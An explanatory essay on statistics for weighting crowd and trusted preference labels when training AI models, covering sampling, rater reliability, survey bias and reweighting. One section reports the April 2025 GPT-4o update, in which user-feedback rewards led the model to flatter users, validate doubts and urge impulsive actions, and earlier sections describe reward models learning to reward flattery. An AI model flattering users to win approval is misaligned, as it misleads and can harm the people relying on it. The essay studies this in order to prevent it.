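The crowd probably makes few mistakes about recipes and many about medical or political claims, so a developer may want to look harder at the second kind. Suppose 90 percent of prompts are routine, and the crowd and trusted judges disagree on 5 percent of them. On the contested 10 percent of prompts, they disagree 40 percent of the time. The true rate of disagreement is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 percent. With 500 independent comparisons, the developer could divide them in several ways:

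| Routine / contested | Margin of error, all prompts | Margin of error, contested prompts | Disagreement before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 / 50 | 2.3 points | 13.6 points | 8.5% |
| 400 / 100 | 2.1 points | 9.6 points | 12.0% |
| 250 / 250 | 2.5 points | 6.1 points | 22.5% |

The middle row follows Neyman allocation, which sets each stratum's sample size in proportion to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers. This gives the most precise overall figure. The bottom row is slightly less precise overall but much more precise on the contested prompts. Neyman allocation requires the developer to know the standard deviations in advance, usually from a small pilot. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) covers the harder case in which the developer has to learn them while spending the budget, and can choose among AI judges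 with different prices.

To undo the oversampling, the developer weights each comparison by one over its chance of selection. In the bottom row, each routine comparison then counts nine times as much as a contested one, and the estimate returns to 8.5 percent. If nobody recorded the chances, the developer can't reliably correct the 22.5 percent estimate. The same problem arises when staff pick interesting cases by hand.

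This is also the danger in choosing items only for how informative they seem. *Metric Match* (2026) considers which items people should label, on a fixed budget, to measure how closely an AI judge matches human scores. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about pairs of replies that are nearly tied. If the confidence interval for the difference in reward lies entirely above zero, the winner is already clear even if the interval is wide, so the next question should go to a pair whose interval includes zero.

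Choosing near-ties for the trusted judges to label saves labels if the aim is to learn which reply wins each pair and the right people are judging. It could go badly wrong if the pairs are chosen by a reward model trained on the crowd's labels. When the crowd reliably rewards flattery, the reward model will be confidently wrong about flattering replies, so few pairs containing them will look like near-ties. At least part of the trusted set should therefore be drawn at random, without using the reward model.

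### Choosing the next comparison from earlier answers

Public voting sites often use the votes so far to decide which two models to show next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested the effects of this in a simulation with ten models and 10,000 votes. The prompts and replies were real, but a reward model stood in for the human voters. After a start-up phase, the simulated site chose a pair completely at random one time in ten and otherwise chose from the five models then in the lead.

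The researchers calculated intervals that should have contained the true difference between two models' scores 90 percent of the time. When they ignored the selection probabilities, the interval for the worst-affected pair contained the true difference only 40 percent of the time. Weighting each vote by one over its pair's selection probability raised this to 88 percent. The weights matter because a Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single score, which can't fit every pair perfectly. Without weights, the pairs that voters see most often influence the fit most, so a different schedule for choosing pairs can produce a different ranking even with unlimited votes. When the schedule chose pairs almost evenly, intervals from the unweighted human votes also contained the true difference 88 percent of the time.

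Adaptive collection can be worth this extra bookkeeping. In a run designed to identify the best model, choosing pairs at random succeeded in 38 percent of trials, and concentrating on the models still in contention succeeded in 52 percent. Adding an AI judge's predictions, corrected with the human votes, raised the figure to 74 percent. In the main simulation, the AI judge also reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 35.6 percent compared with properly weighted human votes alone.

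The savings depend heavily on the quality of the AI judge. In a separate simulation by Sargent and colleagues that held precision roughly constant, a perfect judge cut the cost of the comparisons by 52.6 percent, a judge halfway between perfect and uninformative cut it by 14.3 percent, and an uninformative one saved almost nothing. They also prove that, as long as human preferences are noisy, if a site lets a pair's chance of selection fall towards zero, its estimate of that pair's win rate no longer improves at the usual rate with more votes. The site therefore still needs some random human comparisons, even if a cheap judge can reduce how many.

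### Splitting money between careful and cheap labels

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how much to spend on trusted judgements and how much on cheap ones. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a close relative of this problem. Two AI models each guess a score for an item. The developer can pay 1 unit to learn which guess is closer to the truth, or ρ units to learn the true score itself (ρ here is a price, not a correlation). In their simplest case, where the choice doesn't depend on the item, the cheap label is worth buying if

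ρ > (information gained from a true score) / (information gained from a cheap label)

If a true score is four times as informative but ten times as expensive, some of the budget should go to cheap labels, but not all of it. As the share of true scores falls towards zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit, unless the cheap labels already provide all the information the true scores would.

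The researchers tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". They used GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model for the guesses. The method gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores, and the intervals still contained the right answer close to the intended 90 percent of the time. However, the researchers calculated the cheap labels from the human scores instead of collecting them, so those labels were never wrong, which the theory also assumes. Real crowd labels contain the very errors that the trusted set is supposed to correct, so this result probably overstates their value for money.

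### Mistakes in the trusted labels

Trusted judges also make mistakes. Some are slips, such as clicking the wrong button or misreading a reply. If 10 percent of answers flip at random, a true share of 70 percent looks like 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 percent. Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this, because the flips pull every estimate towards 50 percent by the same proportion.

The developer can estimate the flip rate by showing judges some of the same pairs twice. If each answer flips independently 10 percent of the time, the two answers will match 82 percent of the time, and an observed 66 percent is corrected to (66 − 10)/(100 − 20) = 70 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their first answer. They add that judging one annotator's reliability takes 15 to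 20 repeats, which is impossible when each judge makes only five comparisons. A small trusted set can still be used to roughly estimate its overall flip rate. With 100 repeated pairs and an 82 percent match, the flip rate could be from about 6 to 15 percent.

Systematic errors are much more dangerous. Suppose the instructions warn trusted judges about flattery so strongly that they choose the agreeing reply 44 percent of the time, when their considered preference is 50 percent. The developer compares this with the crowd's 62 percent, concludes that the crowd is 18 points too high, and subtracts the difference. The corrected figure for all 100,000 crowd comparisons is then 6 points too low. Neither repeated pairs nor a larger trusted set with the same instructions would reveal the problem.

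Only evidence from outside the set can expose such an error. The developer could give a second panel differently worded instructions, or include some pairs in which one reply is demonstrably false. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the task, but only when a great deal depends on the labels, as it surely does for a trusted set used to correct 100,000 other judgements.

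### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

An obvious way to clean up a trusted set is to drop the raters who contradict themselves. The best-known evidence for doing so is in the abstract of the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues, where 18.6 percent of harm verdicts supposedly flip without these raters. The paper's appendix supports a weaker claim, so the figure does not show that almost a fifth of such labels came from unreliable people.

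The ratings come from an earlier project, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The project deliberately used difficult cases, with 64 percent of the prompts in the middle of the range, where a slightly different group of raters can easily change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, treating 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful.

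Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3 percent, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Only the first comparison shows the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. The 18.6 percent appears to be the two counts added together, since 28 out of 150 is about 18.7 percent. The abstract also mentions a shift of more than 13 points in the mean rating, which is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

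Even 11.3 percent would be a strong argument for filtering if the rejected raters were simply wrong. Whether they were wrong depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of that person's ratings. A score near 1 is supposed to indicate weak or absent preferences.

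But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so the filter may favour raters who react to the topic over raters who react to the specific request. A rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a 20 and a dangerous one a 90 is paying attention, yet a rater who judges purely by severity could score near 1, just like someone who clicks at random. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm an 85 would look very consistent.

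The less consistent raters, whom the filter removes, also tended to give lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. If their answers are careless, filtering corrects a lenient bias, but if they sincerely believe that fewer requests are harmful, it removes their view and makes the trusted set stricter than the public. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, although personal traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency. The filter therefore probably doesn't single out one demographic group, though it could still remove an opinion held across all of them.

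Some of the inconsistency is real. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts that a researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7 percent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. But these examples don't establish that the lenient raters are the careless ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

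A developer could test whether the lenient raters are consistent by showing them the same prompts again a week or two later. If their ratings change a lot, they are adding noise, and the developer has grounds to give them less weight. If they return the same low ratings, they hold a different view and belong in a set meant to represent the public. Until someone has run that test, a developer should keep these raters in the set, fix any filtering rule before looking at the results, and publish the estimate with and without the filter.

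## Pooling the two sets and deciding how much the crowd should count

The simplest way to use both sets is to pool them into one. In the running example, the crowd made 200 comparisons for every trusted one, so pooling moves the crowd's figure only from 62 to 61.9 percent. Getting within 2 points of the true figure would take half a million trusted comparisons, and a developer with that many would not need the crowd.

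### Why 100,000 comparisons can be worth 17

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of any sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between people's answers and whether they are in the sample.

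To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be a person's answer. The sample average of G is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation assumes nothing about how people came to be in the sample.

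Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, and 100,000 of them each contribute one comparison, so f is 1 percent. If 1.24 percent of the people who prefer agreement take part, compared with 0.76 percent of the people who prefer correction, the crowd splits 62 to 38. The correlation between taking part and preferring agreement is 0.024, and √((1 − f)/f) is 9.95, so the error is 0.024 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 12 points. If everyone becomes twice as likely to take part, the split is still 62 to 38, because the correlation rises enough to offset the fall in √((1 − f)/f).

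Random samples also have a nonzero correlation, but it is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 10 million users that is 0.0003. The crowd's correlation is 76 times as large, so its estimate is off by 76 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. Meng points out that more data only narrows the usual confidence interval around the wrong value.

A random sample of m comparisons has a mean squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the crowd's squared error gives m = 0.25/0.0144, or about 17. For estimating this one share, the crowd's 100,000 comparisons are about as good as 17 random ones. Meng gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data implied a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would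 be about as accurate as 400 random ones.

Meng's formula assumes that people's recorded answers are their real ones. If the crowd's 12-point error comes from an interface that encourages quick clicks, the participants could be perfectly representative, and the formula would wrongly predict no error. The effective size of 17 still holds because it depends on the size of the error, not its cause.

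### The vaccine surveys

Developers seldom know the true share they are trying to estimate, but researchers who surveyed Americans about COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 could check their results against official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three online surveys with those counts.

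| Survey | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

The two large surveys had tiny margins of error but persistently overestimated vaccination, while the Axios-Ipsos intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculate that a week of the Facebook survey in April was worth fewer than 10 random responses, and that the Census survey had lost more than 99 percent of its effective sample size by May.

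Facebook recruited survey respondents by inviting its active users through their news feeds, and the Census Bureau contacted households for which it had a mobile number or email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access. Facebook's weights ignored education, which left people without a college degree underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But better weights would not have been enough, because the Census survey weighted by education and race and was still 14 points off. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook in the same period.

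A small survey can also be badly wrong. Of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two missed the official figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that about 25,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey in India were as informative as two random ones. A probability-based telephone survey of about 2,700 people there was typically off by 16 percentage points and was as informative as nine random responses. A trusted set could have the same problem, and a developer has no official count to reveal it.

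### A survey can be wrong about levels and useful for changes

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend the Facebook survey, which they help run at Carnegie Mellon University. They agree that it overestimated vaccination, but they designed it to detect sudden local rises in COVID-19 symptoms, which a steady bias does not hide.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object to using the data defect correlation as a measure of quality. Bradley and colleagues calculated it from the total error, so it combines selection with every other source of error. Suppose half of a population is vaccinated, and an interviewer visits a random sample but is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The calculated correlation would be large even though the selection was perfect. The real surveys also differed in wording. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had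 received the vaccine, and one of the answers was "yes, I have", so unvaccinated people who knew someone vaccinated could truthfully say yes. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that this might have reduced false claims of vaccination, but they had no experiment comparing the wordings on the same population.

The correlation can also grow when nobody's willingness to respond has changed. In their example, half the population is keen on vaccination and the other half is sceptical. Sceptics are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20 percent of the keen group is vaccinated, the true rate is 15 percent and the survey gives 18. When 80 percent of the keen group is vaccinated, the true rate is 60 percent and the survey gives 72, so the error has grown from 3 points to 12.

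Bradley and colleagues acknowledge both points, and neither changes the effective size for estimating the national vaccination rate. The effective size can be very different for other questions. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples to see how many responses it would take to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the Facebook survey did. It took nearly 4,000 to match the survey on 27 March 2021, when its ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Yang and colleagues later found that the survey's typical effective size in the United States rose from about 15 to about 10,000 when they estimated the change from one week to the next instead of the level.

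Bradley and colleagues had warned that the large surveys also exaggerated the trend. The two findings are compatible because the typical error in a weekly change was only 0.7 points, but 14 such errors in the same direction add up to about 10 points.

In preference data, a crowd with a 12-point bias can therefore still show which of two topics attracts more flattery, if the bias is similar in both. A reward model depends only on differences between replies, so the bias cancels out when both replies agree with the user or both correct them. When one agrees and the other corrects, the full bias remains in the comparison. The same crowd could therefore judge well which of two corrections is clearer but judge poorly whether to correct the user at all.

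### The best weight for a known bias

Instead of letting the number of comparisons decide, the developer can choose a weight w for the crowd's figure and give the trusted figure the rest. If the two sets are independent and the trusted set has no bias, the mean squared error of the combination is

(1 − w)² × trusted variance + w² × (crowd variance + squared crowd bias)

Raising w reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight at which the total is smallest:

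w = trusted variance / (trusted variance + crowd variance + squared crowd bias)

With 500 trusted comparisons and 100,000 from the crowd, the results are as follows.

| Crowd bias | Crowd's effective size | Best weight on the crowd | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.2 points |
| 2 points | 621 | 55% | 1.5 points |
| 5 points | 100 | 17% | 2.0 points |
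| 12 points | 17 | 3% | 2.2 points |

"Typical error" here is the square root of the mean squared error. The trusted set alone has a typical error of 2.2 points.

The best weights are proportional to the effective sizes. With a 12-point bias, the crowd counts as 17 comparisons against the trusted set's 500, and the best combination is as accurate as 517 random comparisons. Collecting 17 more trusted comparisons would help as much as adding the crowd. With a 2-point bias, adding the crowd more than doubles the effective size of the trusted set.

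Trusting the crowd too much adds far more error than trusting it too little. A developer who gives the crowd 55 percent of the weight, believing that its bias is 2 points when it is really 12, gets a typical error of 6.7 points, three times the error from using the trusted set alone. A developer who believes the bias is 12 points when it is really 2 gets a typical error of 2.2 points instead of 1.5.

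The best weight also depends on how narrow the question is. If the developer wants a separate figure for each of 50 topics, the trusted set's standard error rises to about 16 points. Even a crowd that is 12 points off is then more accurate within any one topic, and the formula gives it 63 percent of the weight, which reduces the typical error per topic to 9.6 points. But if the crowd is 12 points too high in every topic, the average of the 50 combined figures will be about 7.6 points too high. Weighting only reduces this shared bias, so a developer may prefer to estimate the crowd's average error and subtract it.

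### When the bias is unknown

The formula requires the crowd's bias, but the developer can only estimate it from the gap between the two sets. That gap is as uncertain as the trusted figure, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the true bias is 2 points, the observed gap could easily be anywhere from −2.4 to 6.4 points. The formula would give the crowd almost all the weight if the gap were near zero, but about 12 percent if it were 6.4 points.

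At the usual 5 percent level, a significance test on 500 trusted comparisons detects a 2-point bias in the crowd only about 15 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 5,000 comparisons. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the crowd is unbiased.

The developer still has two obvious options. One is to test for a gap between the two sets. If the test finds none, the developer pools them, weighting each by its size, and otherwise uses only the trusted set. The other option is to estimate the squared bias by subtracting the gap's variance from the squared gap, count any negative result as zero, and put the estimate into the formula. The table gives the typical error of each approach in points, assuming independent comparisons.

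| Approach | No bias | 2 points | 5 points | 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set alone | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Test, then pool | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Weight from the estimated bias | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Both approaches beat using the trusted set alone when the crowd is unbiased, and neither does much harm when the bias is 12 points, because a gap that large is easy to detect. Moderate biases are more harmful. The test misses a 5-point bias about four times in ten, and the developer then accepts a figure that is 5 points off. Adjusting the weight gradually reduces the harm but still gives worse results than ignoring the crowd.

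A developer who wants a single number should therefore use the trusted set alone unless they have another reason to think the crowd's bias is small. Past data might provide one. Meng suggests using one election's correlations as a guide to the next, and a developer could do the same with gaps from earlier rounds of labelling. If those gaps were all between 8 and 14 points, a non-significant result this time is more likely to be due to luck than to an improvement in the crowd.

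### Testing before pooling

Gao and Yang (2023) develop a more careful version of the test, the test-and-pool estimator, in *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples*. It first adjusts the crowd's figure for recorded characteristics, such as age. It then calculates a statistic T. For a simple share, T is the squared gap between the adjusted crowd figure and the trusted figure, divided by the variance of that gap. If T is above a cut-off, the estimator uses the trusted set alone. Otherwise it combines the two sets.

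A standard 5 percent test would use a cut-off of 3.84. Without any adjustment, the 12-point gap in the running example gives a T of about 29, and a 2-point gap would give 0.8. Gao and Yang instead choose the cut-off together with the weight on the crowd, to minimize the estimated mean squared error.

They tested the method on 2,000 simulated datasets, each with about 600 trusted observations and 5,000 from the crowd. A hidden trait affected people's answers and, to varying degrees, their chance of joining the crowd. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, and, in brackets, how often the 95 percent interval contained the true value.

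| Method | No hidden bias | Slight | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set alone | 10.4 (95%) | 10.4 (95%) | 10.4 (95%) |
| Always combine | 4.1 (96%) | 8.1 (85%) | 732 (0%) |
| Test-and-pool | 7.6 (92%) | 9.4 (93%) | 10.4 (95%) |

Test-and-pool gets a little under half of the possible improvement when the crowd is sound, and avoids large errors when it isn't. However, the simulation's "slight" bias was about 0.7 times the trusted set's standard error and its "strong" bias about ten times. It left out biases of around two standard errors, where the simple test does worst, such as the 5-point bias in the running example. Gao and Yang's adjustable cut-off may help there, but they did not try it.

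The method also needs a different confidence interval, because an ordinary one doesn't account for the possibility that a slightly different sample might have reversed the decision to pool. Gao and Yang therefore compare T with a second threshold. If T is above it, the crowd is clearly unsuitable and an ordinary interval is safe. If T is below it, they consider every possible size of bias and use the most extreme upper and lower limits, which they approximate by repeatedly resampling the data.

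When the crowd data were sound, this interval was 10 percent narrower than the interval from the trusted set alone, but it contained the true value only 92 percent of the time. A version with a simpler rule for the second threshold contained it 95 percent of the time but was only 1 percent narrower. Gao and Yang acknowledge that the interval may gain little precision even when the estimate itself improves considerably. A developer who has to report a reliable margin of error may therefore gain almost nothing from adding the crowd data with this method.

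The test can accept a sample for one question and reject it for another. Gao and Yang combined 1,000 people from a US population survey with 8,459 from a health survey, whose sampling weights they discarded so that it could stand in for a convenience sample. The test rejected the health survey for estimating how many people were working or retired, but accepted it for education, even though 39 percent of one sample and 21 percent of the other had a high-school education or less before adjustment. The adjustment may have removed most of this difference, or the adjusted figure may have been too imprecise for the test to detect what was left.

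### Shrinking each rater towards the average

Adjusting the weight gradually, instead of using a cut-off, is a form of *shrinkage*. It works better when there are many similar quantities to estimate. A single gap of 5 points could come from bias or luck, but gaps for a thousand raters show how much raters usually differ.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses this to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Some give high scores to everything, and some rarely go far from the middle. For each rater, Raj fits a straight line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100. The line has a slope and an offset. Raj then moves each of them towards the population average, leaving the rater's own estimate with a weight of

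τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose raters' true offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and five ratings from one person give an offset of 15 points above average with a standard error of 9. The weight is 100/(100 + 81), or 55 percent, so the shrunken offset is about 8 points above average. With more ratings, V falls and the person's own estimate counts for more.

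On ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM, this reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6 percent compared with one line for everybody. Fitting a separate line to each person without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0 percent. The improvement on the PluriHarms ratings was 9.7 percent. Shrinkage made predictions worse when a rater had only about three ratings and better when they had five or more. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per rater before they stopped making predictions worse. Most of the benefit in PRISM came from correcting the offsets.

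Shrinkage improved results on average, but it helped 72 percent of raters and hurt 28 percent. It moves people with few ratings furthest towards the average, so if members of a minority tend to rate less often, it will remove more of what is distinctive about their judgements. Raj recommends checking for this when unusual views matter. On a different dataset, with reward models trained to score coherence, the method more than doubled the error for two of four base models.

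Shrinkage of this kind does not fix the crowd's preference for agreement. If a rater's slope is positive, changing the slope and offset cannot change which of two replies gets the higher score, so the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3 percent. More importantly, shrinkage moves each rater's estimated slope and offset towards the crowd's average, so if most of the crowd shares a bias, the estimates for an unusually accurate rater move towards it too. To correct a shared bias, the developer needs to shrink towards a target that comes from the trusted set.

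### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A wrong weight can do more damage in training a model than in computing an average, because training pushes the model towards whichever reply has the highest combined reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

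OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores replies during training with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

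The company gives no figures for the weights, but an invented example shows how much they can affect the result. Suppose the primary signal gives a correcting reply a lead of 0.5 over an agreeing one, and the thumbs signal gives the agreeing reply a lead of 1.5. If the thumbs signal has 10 percent of the weight, the correcting reply leads by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.30. If it has 30 percent, the agreeing reply leads by 0.10. With the same penalty as in the earlier example (τ = 0.1), a model that initially gave the two replies equal probability would favour correction by 20 to 1 in the first case and agreement by nearly 3 to 1 in the second, even though the signals themselves are the same.

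It is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

OpenAI made a second weighting mistake when it decided whether to release the model. Trials with a small share of users looked good, but they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so users who like flattery would have made the model look better in both training and the trials. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this "the wrong call." The testers were in effect a small trusted set, but their feedback was vague. None of them had specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI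 had no release test for it. A few hundred careful comparisons between agreeing and correcting replies would have been much harder to dismiss than the testers' impression.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." The longer account added that OpenAI would test for sycophancy before releases, take hands-on testing more seriously, and be prepared to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. OpenAI did not promise to stop using feedback from users.

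Later reporting suggests that such feedback had been central to GPT-4o. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal article that traces much of the model's popularity to training on side-by-side choices, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. According to the article, engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe, and chief executive Sam Altman referred to such signals in a memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) dates the memo to 1 December 2025 and says it called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

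Some users remained attached to GPT-4o long after OpenAI withdrew the April update. When the company was about to retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some complained that its successor's extra guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. These users are a tiny, self-selected group, but they had many months to reconsider, so a careless click does not explain their preference. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would count their attachment in the model's favour, even if OpenAI's experts thought the relationship was bad for them.

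## Reweighting the crowd to match a target population

In the characteristics-only design from the first section, a reference sample shows the make-up of the target population but contains no judgements. The crowd supplies all the judgements, and the developer decides how much each one counts.

Suppose each of the 100,000 comparisons in the running example comes from a different judge, and the crowd is much younger than the users it should represent.

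| | Share of crowd | Share of target | Weight | Prefer the agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 68% |
| 35 and over | 20% | 60% | 3 | 38% |

The crowd's figure is 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 38 = 62 percent. To correct it by *post-stratification*, the developer sorts the judges into groups and weights each judge by their group's share of the target divided by its share of the crowd. Each younger judge gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each older judge a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the figure becomes 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 38 = 50 percent.

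Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it now leans heavily on the 20,000 older judges. Kish's formula, a standard approximation in survey statistics, gives the cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights sum to 100,000 and their squares sum to 80,000 × 0.25 + 20,000 × 9 = 200,000, so the effective sample size is 100,000² / 200,000 = 50,000. The standard error rises from about 0.15 to 0.22 points.

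Losing half of such a large crowd adds little error. The reference sample adds more. If the developer learned the target's age mix from 500 random users, the 60 percent figure has a standard error of 2.2 points. Because the two age groups' answers differ by 30 points, this adds an error of about 0.3 × 2.2, or 0.7 points, to the weighted figure. Asking those 500 people for judgements instead would have given a standard error of 2.2 points. Recording their ages therefore gives about as precise an estimate as 5,200 random judgements would, as long as age accounts for the whole difference between the crowd and the target.

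The same method works for prompts. In the first section's example, nine in ten crowd comparisons were about trivial mistakes, but only half of users' mistakes are trivial. Comparisons about trivial mistakes therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.9 and those about serious mistakes get 0.5/0.1, which gives an effective sample size of 36,000.

### Raking when only the totals are known

Post-stratification requires knowing each group's share of the target population. Five age bands, four levels of education and ten regions make 200 groups, and some will contain hardly any judges. The developer may also know how many users are young and how many have degrees, but not how many young users have degrees.

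*Raking* needs only the total for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. Suppose 40 percent of the target population is under 35 and 40 percent has a degree. The table shows each group's share of the weighted crowd, in percent.

| | Under 35, degree | Under 35, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
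| Crowd | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| After matching age | 25 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| After matching education | 18.2 | 20 | 21.8 | 40 |
| After matching age again | 19.0 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 38.8 |

Matching education lowers the share of people under 35 to 38.2 percent. Matching age again restores that share and leaves 40.2 percent with degrees, and a few more rounds of matching remove the remaining error.

Raking preserves the relationship between age and education found in the crowd. The odds of having a degree were 5/3 as high among younger judges as among older ones before raking, and they still are afterward. If the relationship is different in the target population, raking will match the totals for age and education but get the sizes of the four groups wrong. This matters if, say, older people without degrees have unusual opinions.

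### Estimating each person's chance of taking part

Participation-probability weighting treats the crowd like a probability sample, weighting each judge by one over their probability of taking part. Unlike in a true probability sample, the developer has to estimate these probabilities, and can't do so from the crowd set alone because it includes only people who took part.

*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) shows how to use a reference sample to estimate people's chances of taking part in the crowd. Suppose the assistant has 10 million users and the developer draws 1,000 of them at random, so that each represents 10,000. If 400 are under 35, there are about 4 million younger users and 6 million older ones. The crowd contains 80,000 younger users and 20,000 older ones, so their estimated chances of taking part are 2 percent and 0.33 percent.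 The weights are the inverses of these chances, 50 and 300, and have the same 1 to 6 ratio as the post-stratification weights of 0.5 and 3.

With many characteristics, the developer can estimate the chances by logistic regression. Chen and colleagues choose the coefficients so that, for every characteristic x,

sum of x over the crowd = sum of d × π(x) × x over the reference sample

Here d is the number of people each member of the reference sample represents, and π(x) is the predicted chance of taking part. The left side is the total of x in the crowd, and the right side is the total the model predicts. If x is 1 for older people and 0 for everyone else, the model must predict 20,000 older judges, the number in the crowd.

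A model trained on the two samples combined can predict which sample each person came from. In the example, the combined data has 80,000 younger crowd judges and 400 younger reference users, and 20,000 and 600 older ones. Weighting each crowd judge by the probability of coming from the reference sample divided by the probability of coming from the crowd gives 400/80,000 for younger people and 600/20,000 for older people, which have the correct ratio of 1 to 6. Weighting by one over the probability of coming from the crowd wrongly treats that probability as the chance of taking part. It is 99.5 percent for younger people and 97.1 percent for older people, so the weights are nearly equal and the crowd's 62 percent changes only to 61.9. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this second method removed only about half of the crowd's bias, even with the right characteristics in the model.

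### Two models, one of which may be wrong

Instead of using weights, the developer could fit a model to the crowd's answers that predicts how likely a person of a given age is to prefer the agreeing reply, then average its predictions over everyone in the reference sample. In the example this also gives 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 38 = 50 percent.

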